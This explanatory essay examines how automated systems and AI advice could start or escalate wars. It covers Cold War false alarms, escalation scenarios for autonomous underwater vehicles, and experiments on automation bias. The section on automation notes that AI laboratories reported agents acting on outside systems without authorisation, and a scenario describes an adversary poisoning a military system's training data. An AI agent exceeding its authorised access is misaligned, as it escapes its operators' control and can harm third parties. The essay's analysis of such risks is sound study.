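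The next serious alarm came at night, on 3 June 1980. NORAD constantly sent test messages to other command posts to check the lines, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. A 46-cent chip failed, and some of the zeros turned into twos. Screens at the command posts showed two missiles, then 200, and the totals kept changing and differed from one headquarters to another. Bomber crews started their engines. Once again the satellites and radars showed nothing, and the erratic numbers were another reason to doubt the alarm. The fault returned three days later, and engineers eventually traced it to the chip.

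Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, described one such alarm in his memoir *From the Shadows*. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, woke at three in the morning to a call from his military assistant, who told him that 220 missiles were coming. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski believed that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was about a minute from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that the other warning systems had detected nothing. Writers often link this story to the 1979 alarm, but the time of the call fits June 1980 better.

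Two senators, Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, investigated the warning system in 1980. They found that in the eighteen months to the end of June it had prompted 3,703 routine conferences among duty officers to evaluate possible threats. Another 147 conferences dealt with signs serious enough that officers had to judge whether an attack might be under way, though no attack was. Attacks are so rare that the officers had every reason to expect an alarm to be false, which helps to explain why they stayed calm. The same expectation would have been disastrous if an alarm had been real, which is presumably what bothered Shulman.

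### Petrov's guess

The Soviet Union had a similar scare on 26 September 1983, when relations with the United States were very tense. Its air force had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for a new network of early-warning satellites when its computers reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. The system rated the warning highly reliable, but the satellite had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

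Petrov had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, who would have had very little time before the missiles landed. Keating writes that Petrov chose not to alert them. In Petrov's own later accounts, he did telephone them, but reported a malfunction. He reasoned that an American first strike would surely involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense. He also didn't fully trust the satellite network, which was new. Another reason he gave was that ground radar had detected nothing, although it could not yet have seen missiles that had only just left the United States. He later said he had been about fifty-fifty on whether the alarm was real.

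These were sensible reasons, but the first was a guess about American strategy. A small opening strike against Soviet leaders and their communications was conceivable, and some people in Moscow feared one. Petrov also believed the choice of duty officer had mattered. He told the BBC that he had a civilian education, whereas his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to follow orders, and he thought they would have reported an attack. Even then, war might not have followed, because other officers, and finally the Soviet leader, would still have had to believe the warning.

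### RYaN

The KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, had meanwhile spent two years looking for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. It called the effort RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Yuri Andropov, then the KGB's chairman, launched it with military intelligence in 1981. Officers in Western capitals received lists of things to watch, such as how many windows were lit at night in defence ministries, where officials parked and whether blood banks were buying more blood.

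Most of what is known about RYaN comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He said that Moscow demanded alarming information and officers abroad supplied it, which alarmed Moscow and led it to demand more. Few of the officers believed that an attack was coming, he said, but nobody wanted to be caught withholding information. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, thought the exercise was a waste of time, but his service took part.

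The KGB also used a computer model to compare Soviet power with American power, according to a 1990 study by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews US intelligence. The government released the study in 2015. The model used some 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data to score Soviet power, with American power set at 100. A Soviet score of 60 or more counted as reasonably safe. By 1984, according to the study, the score had fallen to 45. The result depended on the judgment of KGB officers, who had chosen the weights and set 60 as the safe level.

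RYaN had no single fault like the broken chip, and its users had years rather than minutes to check its results. The extra time helped little because people with doubts had no incentive to report them. RYaN is a closer precedent for the Chinese ship than the missile alarms are, because in both cases people gathered fragments of evidence, used a computer to help combine them, and passed their superiors a result that looked more certain than the evidence justified.

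How dangerous RYaN became is still disputed. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and parts of the Soviet forces went on unusual alert. The board's study concluded that Soviet leaders may have feared an attack. The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argues that they did not. The study also credits American officers with helping to keep things calm by not raising their own alert in response, but adds that they acted on instinct, without knowing how worried the Soviet side might be.

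### Did software cause the 2025 strikes on Iran?

The most serious published allegation concerns an actual use of force. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States attacked three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. An opinion article in Middle East Monitor blamed Mosaic, which it described as an AI program made by Palantir and used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. According to the article, between 6 and 12 June Mosaic flagged a surge of enriched uranium and inferred that Iran was weeks away from having up to five bombs. The article claims that this inference went into IAEA reports and became the justification for war. It cites no documents for any of this.

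Part of it has a basis in fact. MOSAIC was an IAEA project, finished in 2018, to modernise its inspectors' software, and Bloomberg reported that year that Palantir's technology was part of it. But the dates do not fit, because the IAEA sent its member states the crucial report on 31 May, six days before the alleged surge. According to that report, Iran had 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade. This was about 50 per cent more than in February. The figures covered facilities that Iran had declared and inspectors were visiting, so the agency did not need to infer them from social media posts. On 12 June the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, mainly because it had not explained traces of uranium that inspectors had found years earlier at undeclared sites.

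The article also conflates Iran's intentions with the amount of uranium it had. When Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon, he was talking about intentions and did not question the amount of uranium. The article says that President Trump rejected his own intelligence agencies' view that Iran was not building a bomb and relied on outside sources instead, but it offers no evidence that those sources had used Mosaic, so it does not establish a link between Mosaic and the American decision. Palantir's software may well have helped IAEA staff to sort information, and American or Israeli agencies may have used other AI tools, but there is no public evidence that an algorithm's prediction caused the strikes.

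### Why caught errors are a poor sample

The Chinese ship, the missile alarms and the Petrov incident are known as near-misses because somebody found the mistake in time. An error that goes unnoticed and contributes to an attack will probably be recorded as something else, for example a justified strike or an ordinary intelligence failure. The attack may also destroy the evidence. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, partly because a soil sample seemed to contain an ingredient of nerve gas. No AI was involved, and people still dispute the finding. If a chatbot had misread the laboratory's results, outsiders might never have found out.

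Some uncaught errors become known, usually because of the damage they do. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, an American strike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating reports that outdated data was the likely cause, and investigators are still asking what part the Maven system played. CNN had earlier reported, according to a summary by Report, that commanders ignored a warning that the information was badly out of date. The error occurred in a war that had already begun, but it is a reminder that a person can receive a correct warning about bad data and still go ahead.

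Secrecy further distorts the sample of known cases. Petrov's story became public only after the Soviet Union collapsed, and American officials have released far more about their alarms than Russian or Chinese officials have about theirs. People who collect stories about false alarms can also easily overlook cases of false reassurance, in which a system misses real preparations for an attack.

The fact that the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 didn't lead to war doesn't prove that they were safe. If each had carried a hypothetical one in five chance of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war all three times would still have been 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent. Three peaceful outcomes are therefore too few to show whether the risk was very high or close to zero.

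These incidents are more useful as evidence about what makes a human check work. In 1979 and 1980, officers could compare the computer's output with reports from the sensors, and their procedures required them to, so they did not need unusual courage or insight. Petrov could not make such a comparison in time, so the response depended much more on who was on shift and that officer's temperament. The officials who received the report about the Chinese ship had one advantage over Petrov, because somebody could have read the manifest before the aircraft took off. But the intelligence report looked standard and gave them no reason to ask for the manifest.

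## Can an automated system start a war that nobody chose?

The duty officers at NORAD, Petrov's superiors and the officials who called off the boarding could all still hold back, because nothing would happen until somebody gave an order. In automated self-defence, leaders give the order beforehand by approving a rule, for example that a warship's gun may fire at any missile heading for the ship. Months later a sensor detects something that fits the rule, and the gun fires without a new decision.

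For more than a century, navies have used mines that explode without anyone choosing the moment or the ship. In April 1988 the American frigate *Samuel B. Roberts* struck one in the Persian Gulf. The United States concluded that Iran had laid it, and President Reagan and his advisers chose to retaliate. Four days after the explosion, American forces destroyed two Iranian oil platforms and sank several Iranian vessels. A system that could retaliate by itself would remove the time that people had to make that choice.

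Leaders would have partly chosen a war that began like this, since they would have approved the rule. But they would have approved it for the cases they had imagined, and a different case might trigger it. Of the four conditions of control, they would keep only limited authority, because they could reject the rule in advance but could not refuse an individual shot. They would know how the rule works only from testing, and they would have no time to decide once it was triggered. Erskine and Miller worry less about machines escaping human control than about leaders handing over decisions because software that imitates judgement seems to possess it.

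### What states already automate

The case for automation is strongest in cyber defence, because an attack can do its damage before anyone reads the alert. Deeks and colleagues thought it entirely possible that states would go beyond blocking attacks and program their systems to strike back at the computers responsible. They quoted a senior Obama-era Pentagon official who argued that if American robots had to wait for human permission, they would lose to enemy AI that did not. They also noted that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons did not cover cyber operations.

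The United States may have tried to build such a system. In 2014 Edward Snowden, the contractor who had leaked secret files from the US National Security Agency, told *Wired* magazine about an agency project called MonsterMind. He said it would search internet traffic for signs of a foreign attack, block the attack and automatically retaliate. The government has not confirmed his account. Snowden objected that attackers disguise their location. Someone in China could route an attack through Russia, and the American system might then disable a Russian hospital.

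An attacker could also deliberately use automated defences to start a war between two other countries. Deeks and colleagues describe an aggressor that takes over computers in a third country and attacks from there, hoping the victim's automated defences will hit back at the wrong state. It might choose computers that run the third country's critical infrastructure, so that the counterattack does enough harm to provoke retaliation. It could add forged videos and fake chatter about war plans, which the victim's software may also treat as evidence.

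In 2026, AI laboratories reported that some of their own agents had acted on outside computer systems without authorisation. Such agents can therefore exceed the limits their makers intended, but the reports do not establish that any state's cyber agents have done so or that an intrusion of this kind would amount to an armed attack.

Defences against missiles and drones are older and much better known. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, illustrates the problem of reaction time with the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects warships at close range. A missile flying at the speed of sound covers the last mile in under five seconds, so the crew can set the gun beforehand to fire automatically.

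Such weapons have made fatal errors. In 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado near the Iraqi border, killing both crew members, after its computer classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The Patriot's operators could have held fire, but they had seconds to decide and no other source to check. Nobody considered war between Britain and the United States because they were allies, but after the same mistake over the Taiwan Strait, it would be harder to convince the other side that it was an accident.

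Still, these defences usually destroy an incoming object and then stop. In an essay for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, Fukuda (2020) rates their risk of escalation as relatively low for that reason, provided that a person can intervene. He is more worried about offensive systems and about cyber or electronic counterattacks. The separation between defensive and offensive systems may not last, because engineers can connect a defence to other weapons. Deeks and colleagues foresee networks in which detecting an incoming missile would also trigger an automated counter-offensive, or in which a system would fire first because it calculated that an attack was imminent.

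Uncrewed ships and submarines are a newer problem because they move around and meet foreign craft that their designers have never seen. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the Hoover Institution held a tabletop game about encounters between uncrewed vessels and Chinese forces. According to Breaking Defense (2024), a CNAS scholar argued in the report on the game that the existing rules of the road are inadequate, ambiguous or impossible to apply when a vessel has no crew.

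### The flawed, the poisoned and the competitive system

Deeks has since written three scenarios about underwater vehicles that carry missiles, to work out who would be legally responsible in each. The scenarios also show how a rule can lead to the use of force even though the people who wrote it never wanted that result.

State A builds a fleet of these vehicles and leaves them at sea indefinitely, with instructions to fire at the source of any attack or imminent attack. The vehicles have passed the military's usual tests, both during development and in realistic conditions. Two warships from State B then cross State A's territorial sea, which international law allows if they pass peacefully. The vehicles classify the crossing as an imminent attack and sink both ships, killing sailors on board. State A's leaders learn of this at about the same time as State B's leaders. The engineers may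 have used too little training data or made the system too sensitive, or the navy may have sent it into waters it was not suited to, but State A may never find out the cause.

In the scenario of the poisoned system, State B secretly corrupts the data from which State A's vehicles learn to recognise threats. State B knows that the vehicles may then fire at harmless objects, though it does not necessarily want them to. The vehicles later mistake a cruise ship from State C, with 1,000 passengers, for a warship about to attack, and launch missiles at it and at a naval operations centre on State C's territory. State C can see that State A's missiles have hit its people and territory, but it cannot see what State B did. State B could also have hacked the vehicles after testing, and then the fault would not have shown up even in excellent tests.

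The competitive system needs neither a malfunction nor a saboteur. State A's vehicles detect several of State B's vehicles just outside State A's territorial sea. The encounter then goes through four steps:

1. State A's vehicles move closer and use active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound, to learn about the strangers' weapons and electronics.
2. State B's vehicles jam the sonar, as their training requires.
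3. State A's vehicles treat jamming as hostile and fire warning shots near its source.
4. State B's vehicles defend themselves against anything that shoots in their direction, so they fire missiles and sink all of State A's vehicles.

A warning shot works only if the target understands it as a warning. A captain who sees a shell land ahead of his bow knows that the other ship could have hit him and chose not to. State B's vehicles had a rule about shots that made no exception for deliberate misses. State A may have believed that it was still well short of using force. The US Navy's legal handbook, for example, does not count a warning shot as force.

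Each of these rules was defensible on its own, but together they led to the clash. Neither state had tested the combination because neither expected to meet another uncrewed system. Deeks thinks that trials against a simulated opponent and a higher threshold for responding would very likely have prevented the clash. Human supervision would have been a weaker safeguard underwater than on the surface, because radio waves barely penetrate seawater and an order to stop might not reach the vehicle.

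### Eighteen seconds

Suppose these four steps are the bottom of a ten-step ladder, and step 10 is a missile attack on naval bases. Each system responds one step above the last provocation, so State A acts at step 1, State B responds at step 2, State A at step 3, and so on. Going from step 1 to step 10 takes nine responses. At two seconds each, that is 18 seconds, less time than a duty officer would need to wake an admiral.

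The numbers are invented, but they make it possible to compare different limits. In most rows of the table, only State A changes its rule.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Step 10 after 18 seconds |
| State A matches the last provocation instead of exceeding it | Step 10 after 34 seconds |
| State A answers one step lower | The exchange alternates between steps 1 and 2 |
| State A may not go above step 5 | Step 6 after 10 seconds, then endless alternation between steps 5 and 6 |
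| State A needs a person's approval for anything above step 4 | The exchange stops at step 4 after 6 seconds, until the person decides |
| Both states wait an hour before each response | Step 10 after nine hours |

If State A's rule adds *a* steps to the last provocation and State B's adds *b*, the exchange climbs by *a* + *b* steps over every two responses. It escalates if the sum is positive, stays level if it is zero and dies down if it is negative. If State B always goes one step higher, State A can slow the climb by answering like for like, but can stop it only by answering more weakly than it was provoked, which is politically difficult for people too.

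The same escalation can happen even if neither state wants to outdo the other. Suppose both programs aim to match the provocation exactly, but each overrates the other's acts by one step. Each then answers one step too high, and the pair reaches step 10 in the same 18 seconds. State B would be unable to tell this from aggression.

Commercial programs that react to each other have produced outcomes nobody chose. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were offering the same textbook on the biology of flies. One seller's program set its price at 0.998 times the rival's, and the rival's program set its price at 1.27 times the first seller's. Each round of adjustments raised the price by about 27 per cent, and it passed $23 million before a person intervened.

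A ceiling limits how severe each act can be, but it doesn't end the exchange. In the table, the two systems keep attacking each other at steps 5 and 6 every two seconds until they run out of ammunition or someone switches them off. A pause for human approval stops the exchange only if the people asked have enough information to refuse. If they approve every request, the exchange still reaches step 10, a few hours later.

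Financial markets offer some evidence that even a very short pause can help. On 6 May 2010 automated trading contributed to a sudden crash in American share prices, and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software suspended trading in the main futures contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. However, an exchange can impose a pause because it has authority over everyone who trades on it, and nobody has similar authority over two navies.

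The example is somewhat reassuring because a pause on one side was enough. State B's system only answered provocations, so it stopped when State A stopped. According to Breaking Defense, participants in the CNAS game similarly thought the United States and its allies should adopt new safety protocols for uncrewed craft even if China refused to, or agreed and then broke its word. But a pause also delays the response to a real attack. State A would lose whatever State B could destroy while State A's officers were thinking, and an enemy that knew about the pause could plan around it.

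### What automation does to threats

So far the machines have only reacted to each other. Governments also use military forces to signal to other governments, above all to deter them. Deterrence fails if the other side misreads the threat or doesn't realise that it can still back down safely.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame in which the research organisation RAND explored this question. The players represented China, the United States and American allies in a future East Asia where all sides had many autonomous systems. Fukuda's essay for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation recounts the moves.

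After China announced that it would impose its will on the region, the United States used a cyber attack to disconnect a Chinese aircraft carrier from the AI system that advised China's commanders. The attack achieved little because the carrier was too old-fashioned to depend on the system. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous. China only watched the exercise, then followed its AI's advice and blockaded a single Japanese port with a single destroyer. The Americans could not see the purpose of the blockade, and it failed.

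China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot down some uncrewed ones. Nobody had died before Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China replied with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets, which retreated out of range with damage and casualties. China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

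RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. In Fukuda's account, though, the deadly turns look more like human choices than a loss of control over machines. The Japanese and American players sank the submarine only after deciding that China's behaviour had become unacceptable. The machines seem to have contributed in two slower ways. China's AI recommended a blockade that its opponents couldn't interpret, and the Chinese players probably felt freer to destroy uncrewed ships and aircraft, though their opponents still cared about those attacks.

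According to RAND, the game also suggested that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, because there is time to think and there are fewer deaths to avenge. It is most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. Japan and the United States were closer to the safer arrangement and China to the more dangerous one, but China kept the initiative while the other two reacted. A government that looked only at who won might wrongly conclude that China's arrangement was better.

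This was one game, and different players might have produced a different war, so its findings are best treated as possibilities to test. One is that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. That makes sense, because a government that stations its own sailors in a disputed strait risks their lives, and its opponent knows that their deaths would be hard to ignore. But the players did not necessarily see replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones as a weaker commitment to an ally.

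Some players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show resolve, warning the other side to keep away because no one would be there to hold the weapons back. An opponent can see a ship change course but can't see a software setting, so it has to take the claim on trust. If it does believe the claim, it may also decide to attack the system before the system can act. RAND expected machines to be especially poor at recognizing signals of de-escalation. If a destroyer slows down and turns its guns away, a human captain may see an offer to stop, while a program that only scores distance and weapons may register no change.

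The temptation to give up control is stronger with nuclear weapons. A threat to retaliate is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal, since the leader could always change her mind. Automatic retaliation removes that doubt. Soviet planners took the problem seriously enough to develop Perimeter, a system designed to allow retaliation even if an attack had killed the leadership. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, consider how AI could make nuclear threats more effective. But the leader's inability to change her mind, which makes the threat credible, also prevents her from stopping retaliation after a false alarm. James Johnson, in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* (2020), argues that even AI that only advises would be "fundamentally destabilizing", because it would replace empathy, intuition and critical thinking. Petrov's guess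 about American strategy is an example of what Johnson fears losing, though intuition also led some people in Moscow to expect an attack that NATO wasn't planning.

### Why a clash need not become a war

The ladder of ten steps depends on a machine controlling every step. Real underwater vehicles carry a few weapons each, and they can't order an attack on a naval base unless somebody has connected them to the forces that would carry it out. States have selfish reasons not to make that connection. Leaders rarely like to give up authority over war, officers dislike weapons that may hit their own side, and an unwanted war is also a disaster for the state whose system starts it. A rival with a skilled hacker could also turn the system against the state that built it.

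These reasons are strong for the upper steps but weaker for the lower ones, where speed is the greatest advantage. A navy may approve ten narrow systems one at a time and link them later, without anyone having approved the whole chain. Deeks and colleagues recommend limiting what an algorithm can do and alerting people when certain conditions arise. Algorithms could also play out an exchange in advance, much as programs for the board game Go do, and warn officials where it might lead.

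After the machines stop firing, governments have to decide what happened. They have usually reacted calmly to the loss of uncrewed craft. In 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, and China returned it within days. In 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike but cancelled it, saying that killing perhaps 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In 2023 a Russian fighter damaged an American drone over the Black Sea, forcing its operators to bring it down in the water. The United States protested but didn't retaliate with force.

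States have responded similarly to software that spreads by itself. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program that struck Ukraine and then spread to companies around the world. The damage is commonly estimated at about $10 billion. Western governments took about eight months to blame Russia publicly, and the United States responded with sanctions.

A clash between machines becomes a war only if governments treat it as one, and past cases suggest they often won't. In all these cases, however, nobody was on board, and people had ordered or carried out the hostile act, so there was no dispute about whether a machine had acted alone. The flawed system in Deeks's example sinks two warships with their crews, and people may then be less forgiving of a machine than of a person.

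Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, tested this in two survey experiments on American national security experts. The experts judged an accident that killed American troops more deserving of retaliation if it involved a rival's AI-enabled weapon than if it involved only human operators. State A's best excuse, that its software had failed, could therefore make matters worse. Perhaps the experts blamed the rival for deploying such a weapon. However, they were less willing to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. The experts answered individually about an imaginary crisis, without colleagues to argue with or an opponent to talk to, so their answers are better evidence of first reactions than of what a government would do.

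A government told that an attack was an automated system's error would have to decide whether that was true, even if it wanted to accept the explanation. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The United States said the crew had mistaken it for an attacking fighter, but Iran insisted the attack was deliberate. No war with the United States followed, partly because Iran was already exhausted by eight years of fighting with Iraq. Deeks suggests that after an error by an automated system, a state should contact the victim at once and perhaps offer access to technical evidence of what went wrong. That evidence might persuade the victim, but it would also reveal to a possible enemy how the state's defences recognise an attack, and the state's own military would have to agree to hand it over within hours.

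## When do people defer to a machine's advice about using force?

A leader can lose control of a decision to use force even when she keeps full authority over it. She may approve a machine's recommendation to strike because refusing seems harder. Deferring can be reasonable, since software with a good record may deserve more trust than a tired minister's hunch. It becomes a problem when a leader's trust in the software doesn't match its record.

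Automation bias, or trusting a system too much, can lead people to follow wrong advice or to do nothing because no alarm has sounded. Algorithm aversion is the opposite: people reject a computer's output even when it is more reliable than their own judgment. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado showed automation bias, while the crew of the *Vincennes*, which shot down the Iranian airliner, may have shown algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the ship's combat system correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew rejected the output. The US Navy's investigation supports a narrower claim, that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

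### How advice can settle a choice

Whoever draws up the options has considerable influence over the choice. Suppose software compares hundreds of possible responses to a neighbour's mobilisation and shows the prime minister the top three. This saves her time, but she may never learn that it left out another response, such as inviting foreign observers to the border, because it had few precedents. In October 1962, President Kennedy and his advisers spent most of the first day of the Cuban missile crisis discussing air strikes. The naval blockade he eventually chose gained support over several days of argument, and a ranking made on the first evening could easily have placed it too low to be discussed.

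A precise number can also end a discussion too early. If a program has data on ten similar crises, seven of which led to war, it may report a 70 per cent chance of war. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent, even if the ten crises were alike. With 1,000 cases and the same share of wars, the range would be 67 to 73 per cent, but the program would still report 70 per cent. Words can hide just as much doubt, and a number with an honest range would have served Kennedy better in 1961, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff told him that a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. An officer who had worked on the assessment later said he had meant about three in ten.

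Lack of time makes both problems worse, because checking advice takes longer than accepting it. So does loss of skill. Some of the clearest evidence that people get worse at a task when software helps them comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), followed doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found growths that can become cancerous in 28 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22 per cent afterwards. Other changes at the centres might explain some of the drop. Intelligence analysts, who judge threats every day, are more likely to lose skill than a prime minister, who may face one decision about war in her career and has little practised skill to lose.

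A leader also has to consider what happens to her if she overrules a warning that proves right. Let *p* be the chance that the warning is right, *R* the political cost of ignoring a true warning and *W* the political cost of acting on a false one. If she thinks only of herself, she will act when

*p* × *R* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

The hypothetical alarm described earlier was right 4.5 per cent of the time, so *R* would have to be about 21 times *W*. This is quite possible, because a surprise attack could end her career, while nobody can prove that an attack she claims to have prevented was never coming. Acting on a false warning sometimes does serious harm to a leader too. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 after warnings about weapons that inspectors then failed to find, and the reputations of both countries' leaders suffered for years. A computer's warning might raise *R* further,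 because it leaves a record with a time and a percentage that an inquiry could quote. There is little direct evidence on how much this would influence a leader.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Researchers need a task with a known right answer to measure deference, so they usually choose one much simpler than a decision about war. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised five times with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

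After most answers, participants received a recommendation from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The instructions described the source either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, regardless of the description.

People with the least background in AI changed their answer after an algorithm's advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with a modest background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI but don't yet know its limits. The differences are only a few percentage points, and the sample included few real experts, with only 25 participants getting full marks on both quiz questions about AI. A changed answer could also be an improvement,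 so these rates are a better measure of how often people relied on the algorithm than of how often they were wrong to do so.

People changed their answers more often in the harder rounds and less often if they had done well during practice. They were most willing to follow a well-tested human analyst, but they preferred the algorithm if the source was still being tested.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. To identify mistakes, they looked only at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. Both figures are low partly because they are percentages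 of all the easier rounds, including those in which the advice was right. Using a statistical model that covered only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the researchers estimated rates of about 8 and 18 per cent.

Kahn and colleagues also found that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and concluded that aversion was much more common than automation bias. The number of rounds casts doubt on this conclusion. They say they counted only rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the person's first answer. That should be about half of the rounds with an algorithm, since there were two possible answers and the advice was right or wrong at random. But the comparison includes about as many rounds as the expected total with an algorithm. Each of the 236 cadets judged five easier aircraft, with four chances in nine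 of getting an algorithm's advice, so the expected total is about 524 rounds, and the comparison includes 516. For the public, the expected total is 1,560 and the comparison includes 1,592.

The count of algorithm aversion therefore seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with a person's correct first answer. If so, many people who kept a right answer were counted as averse to algorithms, and the true rate of rejecting good advice could be far lower. The figures for automation bias are more reliable, because people were counted only if they abandoned a right answer.

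The cadets' better result could have several causes. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick to their answer. The gap persisted after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, though five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The surveys were also three years apart, and the public took theirs in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The researchers suggest that military education and training in AI helped, but say they can't prove it. In their model, a person's background in AI made no significant difference.

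The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the source was well tested, and cared little whether it was a person or a machine. Giving more weight to well-tested sources is sensible, although in this experiment the label had no bearing on whether the advice was right.

### Soldiers who distrust the software

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, say that people in high-stakes settings accept automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when these are demonstrably wrong. That is much higher than the rates in the aircraft experiments. The rate probably depends on how easily people can check the advice and on how good the system normally is. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more of these errors with automation that is consistently accurate than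 with automation whose accuracy varies. Better software could therefore make fewer mistakes but leave people less likely to catch the ones that remain.

Soldiers may resist a machine's advice when a decision involves killing. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes the abstract of a study that tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close copy of a real targeting system. In two experiments, the researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the system's recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations. The experts in Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's surveys were similarly wary of acting on intelligence that AI had analysed.

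Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied a more senior group, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges who were mostly between 36 and 55. In October 2023 they read nine descriptions of a new AI technology used by the US Army in a large war against an equally strong enemy. The descriptions randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control people kept, how many civilians died and who regulated it. After each description, the officers rated their trust in the technology on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a 0-to-1 scale.

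Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise, a difference of less than half a point on the original scale. Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence (0.68) or protecting forces (0.66) than for strikes. They also preferred systems that left people some control and came under international regulation. The summary in *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) was gloomier, reporting that service members questioned the merits of working with AI in such a war. The two findings are compatible because an officer can doubt the merits of working with AI in general and still rate a particular system fairly well.

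But expressing trust in AI on a questionnaire is different from deferring to it. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, yet the officers never received a recommendation to accept or reject, and the imaginary war had already begun. The high marks they gave AI for intelligence collection may still matter before a war, because AI's output is most likely to reach a leader through intelligence.

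| Who | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in nine countries (Horowitz and Kahn) | Identify aircraft | Most reliance on AI among people who knew a little about it |
| Young, university-educated public (Kahn and colleagues) | Identify aircraft | Followed about 18% of wrong advice |
| West Point cadets (Kahn and colleagues) | Identify aircraft | Followed about 8% of wrong advice |
| Israeli military personnel (Schneier on Security) | Judge recommended targets | Aversion, especially with high collateral damage |
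| US war college officers (Lushenko) | Rate imaginary systems | More trust in precise and non-lethal systems; deference not measured |

Automation bias is clearest among young civilians doing an unfamiliar task with nothing at stake, while aversion to machine advice is clearest among soldiers and experts thinking about the use of force. This suggests that officials are less likely than some critics fear to blindly obey a machine that recommends war, but also that they might dismiss a correct warning. None of the experiments tested errors of omission, in which people become less vigilant because the system has given no warning.

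### From cadets to a cabinet

Horowitz and Kahn had good reasons to survey the public. Ordinary people often make similar choices to political elites, and few leaders have used AI enough to develop special habits. But Horowitz and Kahn also point out that relatively junior personnel identify aircraft, not people in the White House, so their argument for surveying the public applies to that job.

A prime minister's situation differs from the cadets' in ways that could make her more or less likely to defer to a machine. She can't compare the advice with a picture, and she may not learn for years whether it was right, so she is less able to catch a mistake. On the other hand, she usually has hours or days rather than seconds, and advisers who can object. People who reach high office also tend to be confident in their own judgement, and in the experiment, people who had done better in practice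 were harder to sway. But her confidence may have little to do with how well she reads a foreign government.

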